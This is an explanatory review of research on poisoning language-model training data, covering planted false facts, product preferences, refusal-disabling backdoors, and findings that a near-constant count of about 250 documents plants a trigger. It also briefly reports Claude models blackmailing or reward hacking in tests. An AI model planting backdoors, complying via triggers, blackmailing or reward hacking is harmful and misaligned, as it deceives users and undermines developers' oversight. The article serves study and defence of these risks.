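# Can a small amount of poisoned training data change a language model's values?

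## Facts, preferences and dispositions in a trained model

Data poisoning means putting material into a machine-learning model's training data in order to change what the model does. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues described such attacks on support vector machines, which are much simpler than large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Large language models made data poisoning more important because developers train them on far more text than anyone could read. Some poisoners may only want a model to repeat a false claim. Others may want it to recommend one company's products, help with requests it would otherwise refuse, or behave like a different character. Whether a small amount of poisoned data can change a model's values depends on the stage of training in which it appears and on what counts as a change in values.

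### The training stages and who can reach them

A language model begins by learning to predict text. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs it over a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The model learns grammar and facts this way, as well as much about how people, companies and machines tend to behave in those documents. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller body of selected, higher-quality text. Developers use the term "midtraining" loosely, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training.

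Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Next comes preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model on those labels to score answers, then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Many developers finish with further reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and code.

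Most companies keep their training data secret. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented and released every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so we can use it to get a sense of the proportions. The post-training figures below are for the version that reasons step by step before it answers.

| Stage | Data in Olmo 3 | Who can influence the data |
|---|---|---|
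| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Anyone who can publish text on the web |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Authors of the text the developer selects, and makers of synthetic text |
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples | Staff, contractors, publishers of open datasets, and the models that write answers |
| Preference training (DPO) | 200,000 prompts | Whoever supplies the prompts, and the people or models that write or rank the answers |
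| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 prompts | Whoever supplies the prompts and the marking programs |

The usual view, reflected in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), is that outsiders can poison pretraining data but only insiders can poison the data used in later training. An outsider doesn't even need to own a website, because some pages have comment sections where an attacker could post. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the obvious route is through the people who supply the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that developers often buy this data from outside contractors,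 whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the practicality of this much less.

Whoever publishes a popular dataset or open model has some influence over the post-training of models elsewhere, without access to anyone's pipeline. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, for example, include about 80,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Ettinger and colleagues had two models from other companies, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write many of the answers. For the preference pairs, they took the better answer from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a small Qwen model.

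### What a poisoner might aim at

The simplest target is a false fact, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. That example comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which reports an early experiment that poisoned pretraining and then followed the models through post-training. The paper also gives the example of a model that always rates HP printers above Epson printers, a preference that can't be checked in a reference work as a river's length can.

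A conduct rule governs how a model responds to a request, above all whether it refuses or complies. An attacker might want to change such a rule so that the model gives instructions for a crime. A persona is the broader character that a model presents, made up of dispositions (tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations) that tend to change together. A model that took on the character of the treacherous machine of science fiction might lie, threaten people and resist being shut down, even if no training example had taught it each of these separately. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that gave it a chance to sabotage research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They interpret this as a sign that the model had departed from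 the character that safety training had built. Personas matter for poisoning because narrow training data can shift many dispositions at once, as in emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that sometimes follows training on a narrow set of bad examples.

In practice these targets overlap. The printer preference in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is expressed as a claim that HP makes the more reliable printers. A model that has absorbed this claim may recommend HP for the same reason it would recommend any product with a good record, so it is not obvious that its preferences have changed. Zhang and colleagues put the river and printer examples under one heading, "belief manipulation". Graf and colleagues likewise taught models to favour one car maker, aircraft maker or vaccine maker over another by giving reasons such as safety or cost.

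False facts also affect what a model does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on generated articles and reports that present a claim as true. They then gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, to see which temperature it would use. For most of the facts they implanted this way, the models acted on the falsehood as well as repeating it.

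The distinction between facts and dispositions blurs most when the belief is about AI systems themselves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (earning a high score in ways that defeat the purpose of the request) without demonstrating the behaviour. After training on them, the largest model reward-hacked in 9.1% of test answers, up from 4.7%. Documents that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered the rate to 3.5%. These shifts are modest for a large volume of text, but the descriptions did change the model's behaviour. Training on reactions can apparently affect beliefs too, as *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports. Nobody can safely infer from a poisoned document's wording alone whether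 it will change a model's facts, preferences or conduct.

### Values as measured tendencies

A language model's "values" are measured tendencies in its answers and actions, such as what it recommends, what it refuses, and what it does when two good aims conflict. Using the word this way implies nothing about inner experience. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, similarly counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed, from the pattern of responses, to influence an answer to a subjective question.

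Models' descriptions of their own dispositions are unreliable. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28. The models also understated their own harmful behaviour. Experimenters therefore need other ways to measure dispositions, and none of the several available is satisfactory alone.

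The most sensitive method compares answer likelihoods. The experimenter writes two or more possible answers and computes the probability that the model assigns to each, without letting it write anything. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack on the printer question as a success if the answer favouring HP came out as more probable than the same answer with the names swapped. Where the candidate answers differ in length, a longer answer loses merely because it multiplies more probabilities together, so researchers often take an average per token. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* uses the score

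$$S = \frac{\log P_1 + \log P_2 + \dots + \log P_n}{n}$$

where n is the number of tokens in the candidate answer and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gives to each of them in turn, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The measured effect is then the share of questions on which the answer in question wins after training, minus its share before.

The likelihoods a model assigns to possible answers can reveal a change too small to show in ordinary conversation. But the change may not affect what the model writes, because one answer can become more likely than another when the model would in practice write neither. A common shortcut is to look only at the probability of the first token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) collects earlier evidence that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model then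 writes, and that models favour some letters regardless of the options' content. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found the shortcut reliable for survey questions with fixed options, but did not extend this finding to open-ended expression of values.

The natural measure for conduct rules is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Alternatively, a classifier can count the unsafe answers. These measures are closer to what users encounter, but they are coarse. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a behaviour that would switch off a model's refusals. They found no consistent rise in unsafe answers with their safety classifier, even though the answers had changed drastically and were often incoherent. Such counts also depend on how many times each prompt is tried. An attack success rate is the share of test prompts on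 which the planted behaviour appears. If the behaviour appears in 5% of a model's answers to some prompt, a single answer probably won't show it, but ten independent answers have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of showing it at least once.

Forced-choice scenarios describe a dilemma and make the model pick one of two actions. The answers are easy to score but hard to interpret, because a model with no settled tendency must still pick. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on comparisons between 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral. When neutral answers were allowed in the abstract comparisons but not in concrete dilemmas, the rank correlation between one large Llama model's ranking of values and its choices was about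 0.7 instead of 0.2. When neutral answers were allowed in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. *GYROval* (2026) adds that researchers disagree even about the direction in which forced choice distorts results.

Open questions scored by a judge model come closest to ordinary use. The model under test writes freely, and a second model decides whether the answer shows the disposition. But the answers can be hard to judge. Slocum and colleagues discarded answers that their judge found ambiguous, so their rates cover only the answers it could classify. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that many of their criteria had no clear boundary. One criterion was whether the model had used "overly complex or pretentious language", which a well-behaved model might also do.

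Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model, so a shift on one kind of test is weak evidence of a shift on the others. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to hold that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared models midtrained on stories of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The models ranked in the expected order on two-choice questions, but not on most of the chat tests or on the tests in which they acted as agents.

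### Triggers, rates and counts

A poisoner also has to decide who will see the change. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can easily miss the backdoor. An unconditional change has no trigger and affects everyone who raises the topic. The printer preference is unconditional, so a tester who asks about printers will see it but may take it for an ordinary opinion.

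The poison rate is the poisoned share of the training data, and the poison count is the number of poisoned documents or examples. If 100 documents in a training set of 1 million are poisoned, the count is 100 and the rate is 0.01%. Adding 9 million clean documents lowers the rate to 0.001% but leaves the count at 100. Experiments are needed to determine which measure better predicts the effect. In work by Anthropic and its partners on one simple backdoor, it was the count.

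Poisoning rates can be hard to compare because researchers compute them over different units. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues use the share of tokens, so a rate of 0.1% means a billion poisoned tokens in every trillion. The same rate would be 5.9 billion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data but only 200 of its preference prompts. In SFT, developers also commonly train only on the answers, not the prompts. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gave models similar pro-animal content in two forms, and the models learned from about 5.12 million relevant tokens when it came as documents but only 0.19 million when it came as questions and answers.

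### Poison without a poisoner

Poisoning, strictly speaking, is deliberate, but similar text can also enter a training set by accident. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training had left a gap, where the models fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, most likely from science fiction. The writers of that fiction presumably didn't intend to influence Claude.

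Experiments on deliberate poisoning are relevant to accidental contamination because the effect of training depends on the text, not on its author's motive. But an attacker can choose the wording, repeat it and attach a trigger. Accidental material is usually more scattered, though there may be far more of it, and it can arrive through sources that the developer chose. For example, Ettinger and colleagues used answers written by other companies' models to train Olmo 3, after filtering out examples whose reasoning excessively reflected Chinese political values.

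## The same poison rate applied to facts, product preferences and refusals

One way to test whether a model's values are harder to poison than its factual knowledge is to poison both at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues did roughly this in 2024. They planted four kinds of behaviour in separate models, each time by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, and then gave the models ordinary post-training. Triggered nonsense, triggered leaking of the prompt, and biased answers to factual and product comparisons survived the post-training, but compliance with harmful requests did not.

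### How the experiment worked

The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters and followed the design of OLMo, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poison, scattered at random through the data. Zhang and colleagues considered this share realistic, partly because of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could edit. But 100 billion tokens is about 5% of a full OLMo run, and the models were weak for their size. The 7B model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size.

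All the poison consisted of chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots. The models learned a different format in post-training, since a real attacker would not know which one would be used. Post-training used only clean data. The models went through SFT on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and on the safer answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data from Anthropic, and then DPO on the same two datasets. An effect counted as persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from a clean one after both steps.

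### Nonsense and leaked prompts

The simplest behaviour was to answer with random characters whenever the prompt contained the trigger. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models did this for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they produced no more nonsense than clean models. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the poison rate, the attack worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one million tokens. Because each pretraining run was expensive, they tried the lower rates only for this attack, so the 0.001% result doesn't show whether that little poison can change preferences or refusals.

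The second trigger made a model repeat whatever text came before it, which could expose a company's private instructions. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and scored only the one that leaked most. By this measure, every poisoned model except the smallest leaked more than a clean model did in response to a carefully worded request for its prompt. Neither behaviour has much to do with values, since the model does the same thing whatever the user wanted. But they show that post-training doesn't automatically remove behaviour learned from poisoned pretraining data.

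### Facts and products

The comparisons used no trigger. Zhang and colleagues made 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of answers to factual questions, such as whether Europe or Africa is larger. They chose the favoured product at random and always planted the wrong fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, and the researchers used 40 in the poisoned data and ten in the test of answer likelihoods.

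After post-training, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers more than clean models did, for both products and facts. The paper shows these shifts only in bar charts without printed values. The axes for the increase stop at 25 percentage points, so poisoning changed the outcome of at most about a quarter of the comparisons. The appendix charts how often the planted answer won, on axes that stop at 80%, so it still lost a fair number of comparisons. Poisoning also affected some written answers. For example, after post-training the 7B model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and made up an area for each.

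Graf and colleagues reported more exact figures when they repeated the product test in 2026 with three of the same pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They used smaller models and post-trained them with SFT alone. Clean models preferred the planted answer on 51% to 57% of test questions. The table shows how many percentage points poisoning added to that share.

| Model size | 0.1% poison, before SFT | 0.1% poison, after SFT | 0.001% poison, before SFT | 0.001% poison, after SFT |
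|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

At 0.1%, the poison shifted about a fifth of the answers in every base model (one that has only been pretrained). SFT then removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models, where the remaining one to three points are close to nothing given only 20 test questions per pair. When Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as plain text without speaker labels, it shifted the 1.3B base model almost as much (18.2 points), but the shift was gone after SFT (−0.3).

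This makes the persistence of the product preferences look less certain than it did in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and this attack, and found that the bias survived DPO as well. The two teams may disagree because they used different post-training data, but neither varied the data to test this.

The two studies' poison rates are also less similar than they look. Zhang and colleagues spread their 0.1% over 100 pairs, or roughly 0.001% for each. Graf and colleagues trained a separate model for each pair and gave that pair the whole amount, so their 0.001% results are the closer match to Zhang's. In those results, the effect before SFT grows with model size, probably because the larger models trained on more data and therefore more poison. The 1.3B model trained on about 20 times as much poison as the 65M model.

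### How general was the preference?

Every test question concerned a pair that the model had already seen in the poison. For example, a model that had read 40 comparisons of Citroën and Renault was tested on ten more. To favour Citroën on a quality that the poison had not mentioned, the model had to learn something broader than 40 separate sentences, and in that sense the experiment did plant a preference. But what it learned may have been quite shallow. The two competing answers were the same sentence with the names swapped, so a model could do well by learning that "Citroën" tends to come first in sentences ranking the two.

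The product test also could not have revealed a general disposition. Zhang and colleagues chose each favoured product at random, so their 50 choices shared no principle that a model could extend to new products. To test for a disposition, researchers would have to write poison that favours, say, one country's companies across many pairs, and then ask the model about companies that the poison never named.

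The planted answers in the factual comparisons were all wrong, so a model might have learned a general tendency to answer comparisons wrongly, or even to mislead. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for factual pairs that were not in the poisoned data. They found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on the eight standard tests. That counts against a broad tendency to give wrong answers, but the tests would probably miss a narrower one.

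### Why the refusal attack failed

In the refusal attack, the poisoned data paired harmful requests and a trigger with answers that complied. After post-training, the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent but did not make them measurably less safe.

In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that safety training had overwritten the backdoor, in contrast to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, where planted behaviour had mostly survived it. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, they instead wrote that the models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training, so they could not credit SFT and DPO with removing the backdoor. On this account, the models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, or there was too little poisoned data to teach it.

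The capability explanation fits the order of difficulty among the four attacks. Producing random characters takes no skill, and repeating a prompt takes only copying. A useful answer to a harmful request has to make sense for several sentences, and a model trained on 5% of the usual data struggles to do that on any subject. Zhang and colleagues printed a sample of the 7B model's output from before post-training, and it was close to gibberish.

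But the first explanation may still be partly right. Refusal was the only one of the four targets that the clean data directly opposed. The post-training examples included safe answers to harmful requests, drawn from the same HH-RLHF dataset that had supplied the requests in the poison. There was no particular reason for the post-training data to include anything about HP and Epson. If the outcome depends on whether later training contradicts the poison, a preference could survive simply because no one thought to train against it, and a stronger model would not necessarily be easier to poison. But the same 0.1% might well succeed on a fully trained model if the outcome depends on capability. Zhang and colleagues published only sample outputs, not rates, from before post-training, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributed.

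The comparison with products is also unfair in one respect. Zhang and colleagues used answer likelihoods for products, which are a more sensitive measure than the count of unsafe answers they used for refusals. If they had compared the probability of a refusal with that of a compliant answer, they might have found a shift there too. The experiment therefore shows that 0.1% poison was too little to produce usable harmful answers from these models, but not that refusals resist poison better than preferences do.

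### False facts in models that already know the truth

These pretraining experiments introduced the poison while the models were still learning about the world. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) started from finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tried to overwrite facts the models had already learned, such as the capital of France. They continued pretraining on a corpus that consisted only of statements about 52 test items, written in styles such as news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. Their poison ratio is the share of those statements that are false, so it is not comparable with a rate of 0.1% of all pretraining data.

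When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. The share of answers that were neither clearly right nor clearly the planted falsehood stayed fairly steady, so the models mostly switched from the right answer to the false one rather than becoming vaguer. Their answers about individual facts tended to flip suddenly after a long period without change.

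True statements on a subject evidently offer some protection against poisoning. That may help explain how a tiny share of pretraining data can shift a product preference. The web contains many correct statements about the capital of France but probably few direct comparisons of two printer brands, so poisoned comparisons can outnumber all the others. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

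Churina and colleagues also tested for damage beyond the poisoned facts. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and on HH-RLHF showed no significant change in six of eight conditions. But commonsense reasoning fell sharply, and fully poisoned models did worse on probes for malware requests and for hidden instructions in a prompt. These results do not establish that the models' values changed. By the later stages of training, the models were ignoring formatting instructions and wrote repetitive fragments when asked to justify a false answer, so they may have done worse on the safety probes because of a general loss of ability.

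### From false answers to decisions

A model may prefer a false answer when asked directly and still not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without Triggers*, measured this gap in eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They continued training each model on statements that gave false capitals for some countries, 1,000 per country, and trained a matched control on the true capitals. When asked directly, the poisoned models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of questions.

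The next test was a guessing game with eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. The model answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picked the card that best matched its answers. Poisoned models led the rule to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. The rule can tolerate one wrong answer, which makes the effect look smaller, but the gap appeared in single answers as well. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model gave the answer that fit the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained versions.

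The direct questions could also miss harm. Google's Gemma-2-9B picked the false capital 10.3 points more often in the game, but its overall accuracy dropped by 26.4 points. Tian and Rizoiu explain that when some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the combination can point to a third city. With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's lead in probability had almost vanished in those cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. Any test that records only which answer is more probable can miss this kind of change, including the test for printers and cars.

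Correcting the facts did not always repair the decisions. In one version of the experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true capitals in the training data with false ones, then trained the models on the correct capitals. The models again preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than guessing. Clean models given the same correction got 88.4% right. This result comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements were added alongside true ones instead of replacing them, the models recovered most of their ability to play.

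Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, but police had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on such posts, a Qwen3.5 model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the figure of 183.

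A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the poisoned passages said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, the model still claimed arson arrests in 58.3% of its answers. When the passages mentioned charges instead, it never made that claim, whichever number they gave. The model had learned an account of who was to blame, and repeated it when a user asked for a neutral briefing. That is closer to a political slant than to a wrong answer in a quiz, though it concerns a single event and the poison made up 1.76% of the training tokens.

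### Harmless backdoors as test markers

All of these experiments used models far smaller, or far less thoroughly trained, than the ones companies sell. Outside researchers can't repeat a full commercial pretraining run to test poisoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose, following earlier suggestions, that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs at several poison rates and check which ones survive post-training. Researchers who build detection tools could also test them on these known backdoors.

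Such markers could also help explain why the refusal attack failed. A developer could plant two equally complex harmless behaviours, each requiring several coherent paragraphs, and choose them so that post-training opposes the second but no later training data oppose the first. If the model learned both in pretraining and lost only the second afterwards, contradiction by later data would be the better explanation. If it learned neither, the poison was too sparse for behaviour that complex, even in a full-sized model.

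## Why 250 documents were enough for a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues measured their poison as a share of the training data. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of that data, according to the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. On that assumption, large models look safe, because even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. But in October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from the Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a simple backdoor took only 250 documents of that length, and that the number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew.

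### The pretraining experiment

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, the team also tried half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each version.

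The planted behaviour was writing nonsense after the trigger, the simplest of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues had tried. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it at any point in pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. With natural logarithms, it equals e⁻ˢ, where S is the average log-probability per token defined in the first section. A perplexity of 200 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 200 equally likely tokens.

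With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. Text was already visibly damaged at an increase of 50. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

The number 250 is the smaller of the two totals that worked, so the true minimum could be lower. Anthropic's charts show that the 7B and 13B models began to break down after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have narrowly failed. The 600M models needed roughly 150 to 250.

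The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of several training sets this would be, and how many documents the usual 0.1% would amount to in each. Of these training set sizes, the team tested only the first two.

| Training set | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (smallest in the experiment) | 0.007% | about 3,600 |
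| 260 billion tokens (the 13B model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.000003% | about 9 million |

The rate fell by a factor of 43 between the first two rows, yet the attack worked in both. The result also fits the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, whose lowest rate, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, is still about 600 documents of this length.

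The larger models were also trained on more data, so the number of poisoned documents needed could have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out. More clean text may have diluted the poison while larger models learned faster from the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the data varied the amount of clean text but kept the model the same size, and the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. This is some evidence against the cancellation explanation, but the runs cover only a fourfold range of data.

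### A switch from English to German

Producing nonsense is more a breakdown than a skill, so Souly and colleagues also planted a more orderly behaviour, switching from English to German when the trigger appears. To save money, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. After a given number of poisoned samples, the model switched language about as often at the lower shares as at the higher ones, even though it had read far more clean text. It stayed in English when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase.

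How the poison was spread also mattered somewhat. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When the team packed more poison into each batch, the model needed more of it in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, however much poison each update contains. In another test, the attack succeeded after four batches of only poisoned samples, or about 4,000 samples, whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining.

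Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The team trained until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued without poison for at least 1,700 updates. The rate fell at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to show a pattern. In a separate run with five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the last.

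### Harmful requests in fine-tuning

The experiment closest to a change in values used supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, and taught it to comply when the trigger followed the request. The poisoned examples showed the model complying after the trigger, and an equal number of clean examples showed it refusing harmful requests without the trigger. The rest of the data was harmless instructions.

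As the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate barely changed. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and refused all of them when it was absent.

The team summarised the Llama results with a formula,

$$A = 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^k)}$$

where A is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. As k grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and A approaches a ceiling of 86%. To keep A the same when the training set grows from n₁ to n₂ examples, an attacker needs

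$$\Delta k = \frac{\ln(\ln n_2 / \ln n_1)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

additional poisoned examples. For an increase from 1,000 to 100,000, that is only 3.4. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one can't tell us what would happen with billions of examples. For the language switch in Pythia, the best formula did not include the size of the training set at all.

The researchers repeated the refusal experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, although this model needed more of them than Llama. The researchers could not determine why it needed more, because OpenAI had not published how the service trained its models. In the language-switch experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the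 training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These counts are constant only with respect to the amount of clean data. They change with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

In the refusal experiment, the clean data added to the larger training sets consisted only of harmless instructions. The number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, so it did not grow with the training set. The experiment shows that unrelated data does little to dilute this backdoor, but it did not test whether thousands of additional refusals would dilute it more.

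### Why clean text dilutes a backdoor so little

One explanation Souly and colleagues propose is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the larger amount of clean text they are trained on. Their best evidence came from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), in which Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Depending on the experiment, the poisoned examples contained helpful answers to harmful requests, hostile answers about Joe Biden, or, in the only backdoor experiment, code that had a security flaw whenever the prompt gave a certain year.

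Bowen and colleagues scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during training. They estimated by regression that the score of a model ten times larger rose about 0.15 more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political bias. For the code backdoor, the difference was about 0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Larger models seemed harder to poison in Google's Gemma-2 family, though this may be because the smallest was unusually easy. Without Gemma-2, the difference for the backdoor was also statistically significant. The evidence that larger models are easier to poison is therefore fairly good in general but weaker for backdoors, the case this explanation depends on.

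Model size can't be the whole explanation anyway, because the count also held steady when the same Llama model trained on 100 times as much data. The other likely reason is that the trigger is rare. Suppose that k poisoned documents show what follows some cue, and that m clean documents show something else following it. The poisoned share of the relevant evidence is then

$$\frac{k}{k+m}$$

If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody else uses, m is zero and the share is 100%, no matter how many other documents the corpus contains. Clean text can still cause some forgetting, as the language-switching experiment showed, but it contains no examples of a different response to the trigger.

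Theorists have begun to study why so little poison is enough. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyzed a very small network that sorts points into two classes. An attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those points the wrong label. If the network's internal features are fixed, the trigger strength needed for a successful attack grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If the network can learn a new feature, it learns one that detects the trigger, and the strength needed grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth then requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times. Feature learning gave attackers the same advantage in small image classifiers.

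This helps explain why modern networks are easy to backdoor, but not why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data set grows. In the theory, success still depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, so if the trigger's strength stays the same, a data set ten times larger needs ten times as many poisoned points. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean for a phrase in a document.

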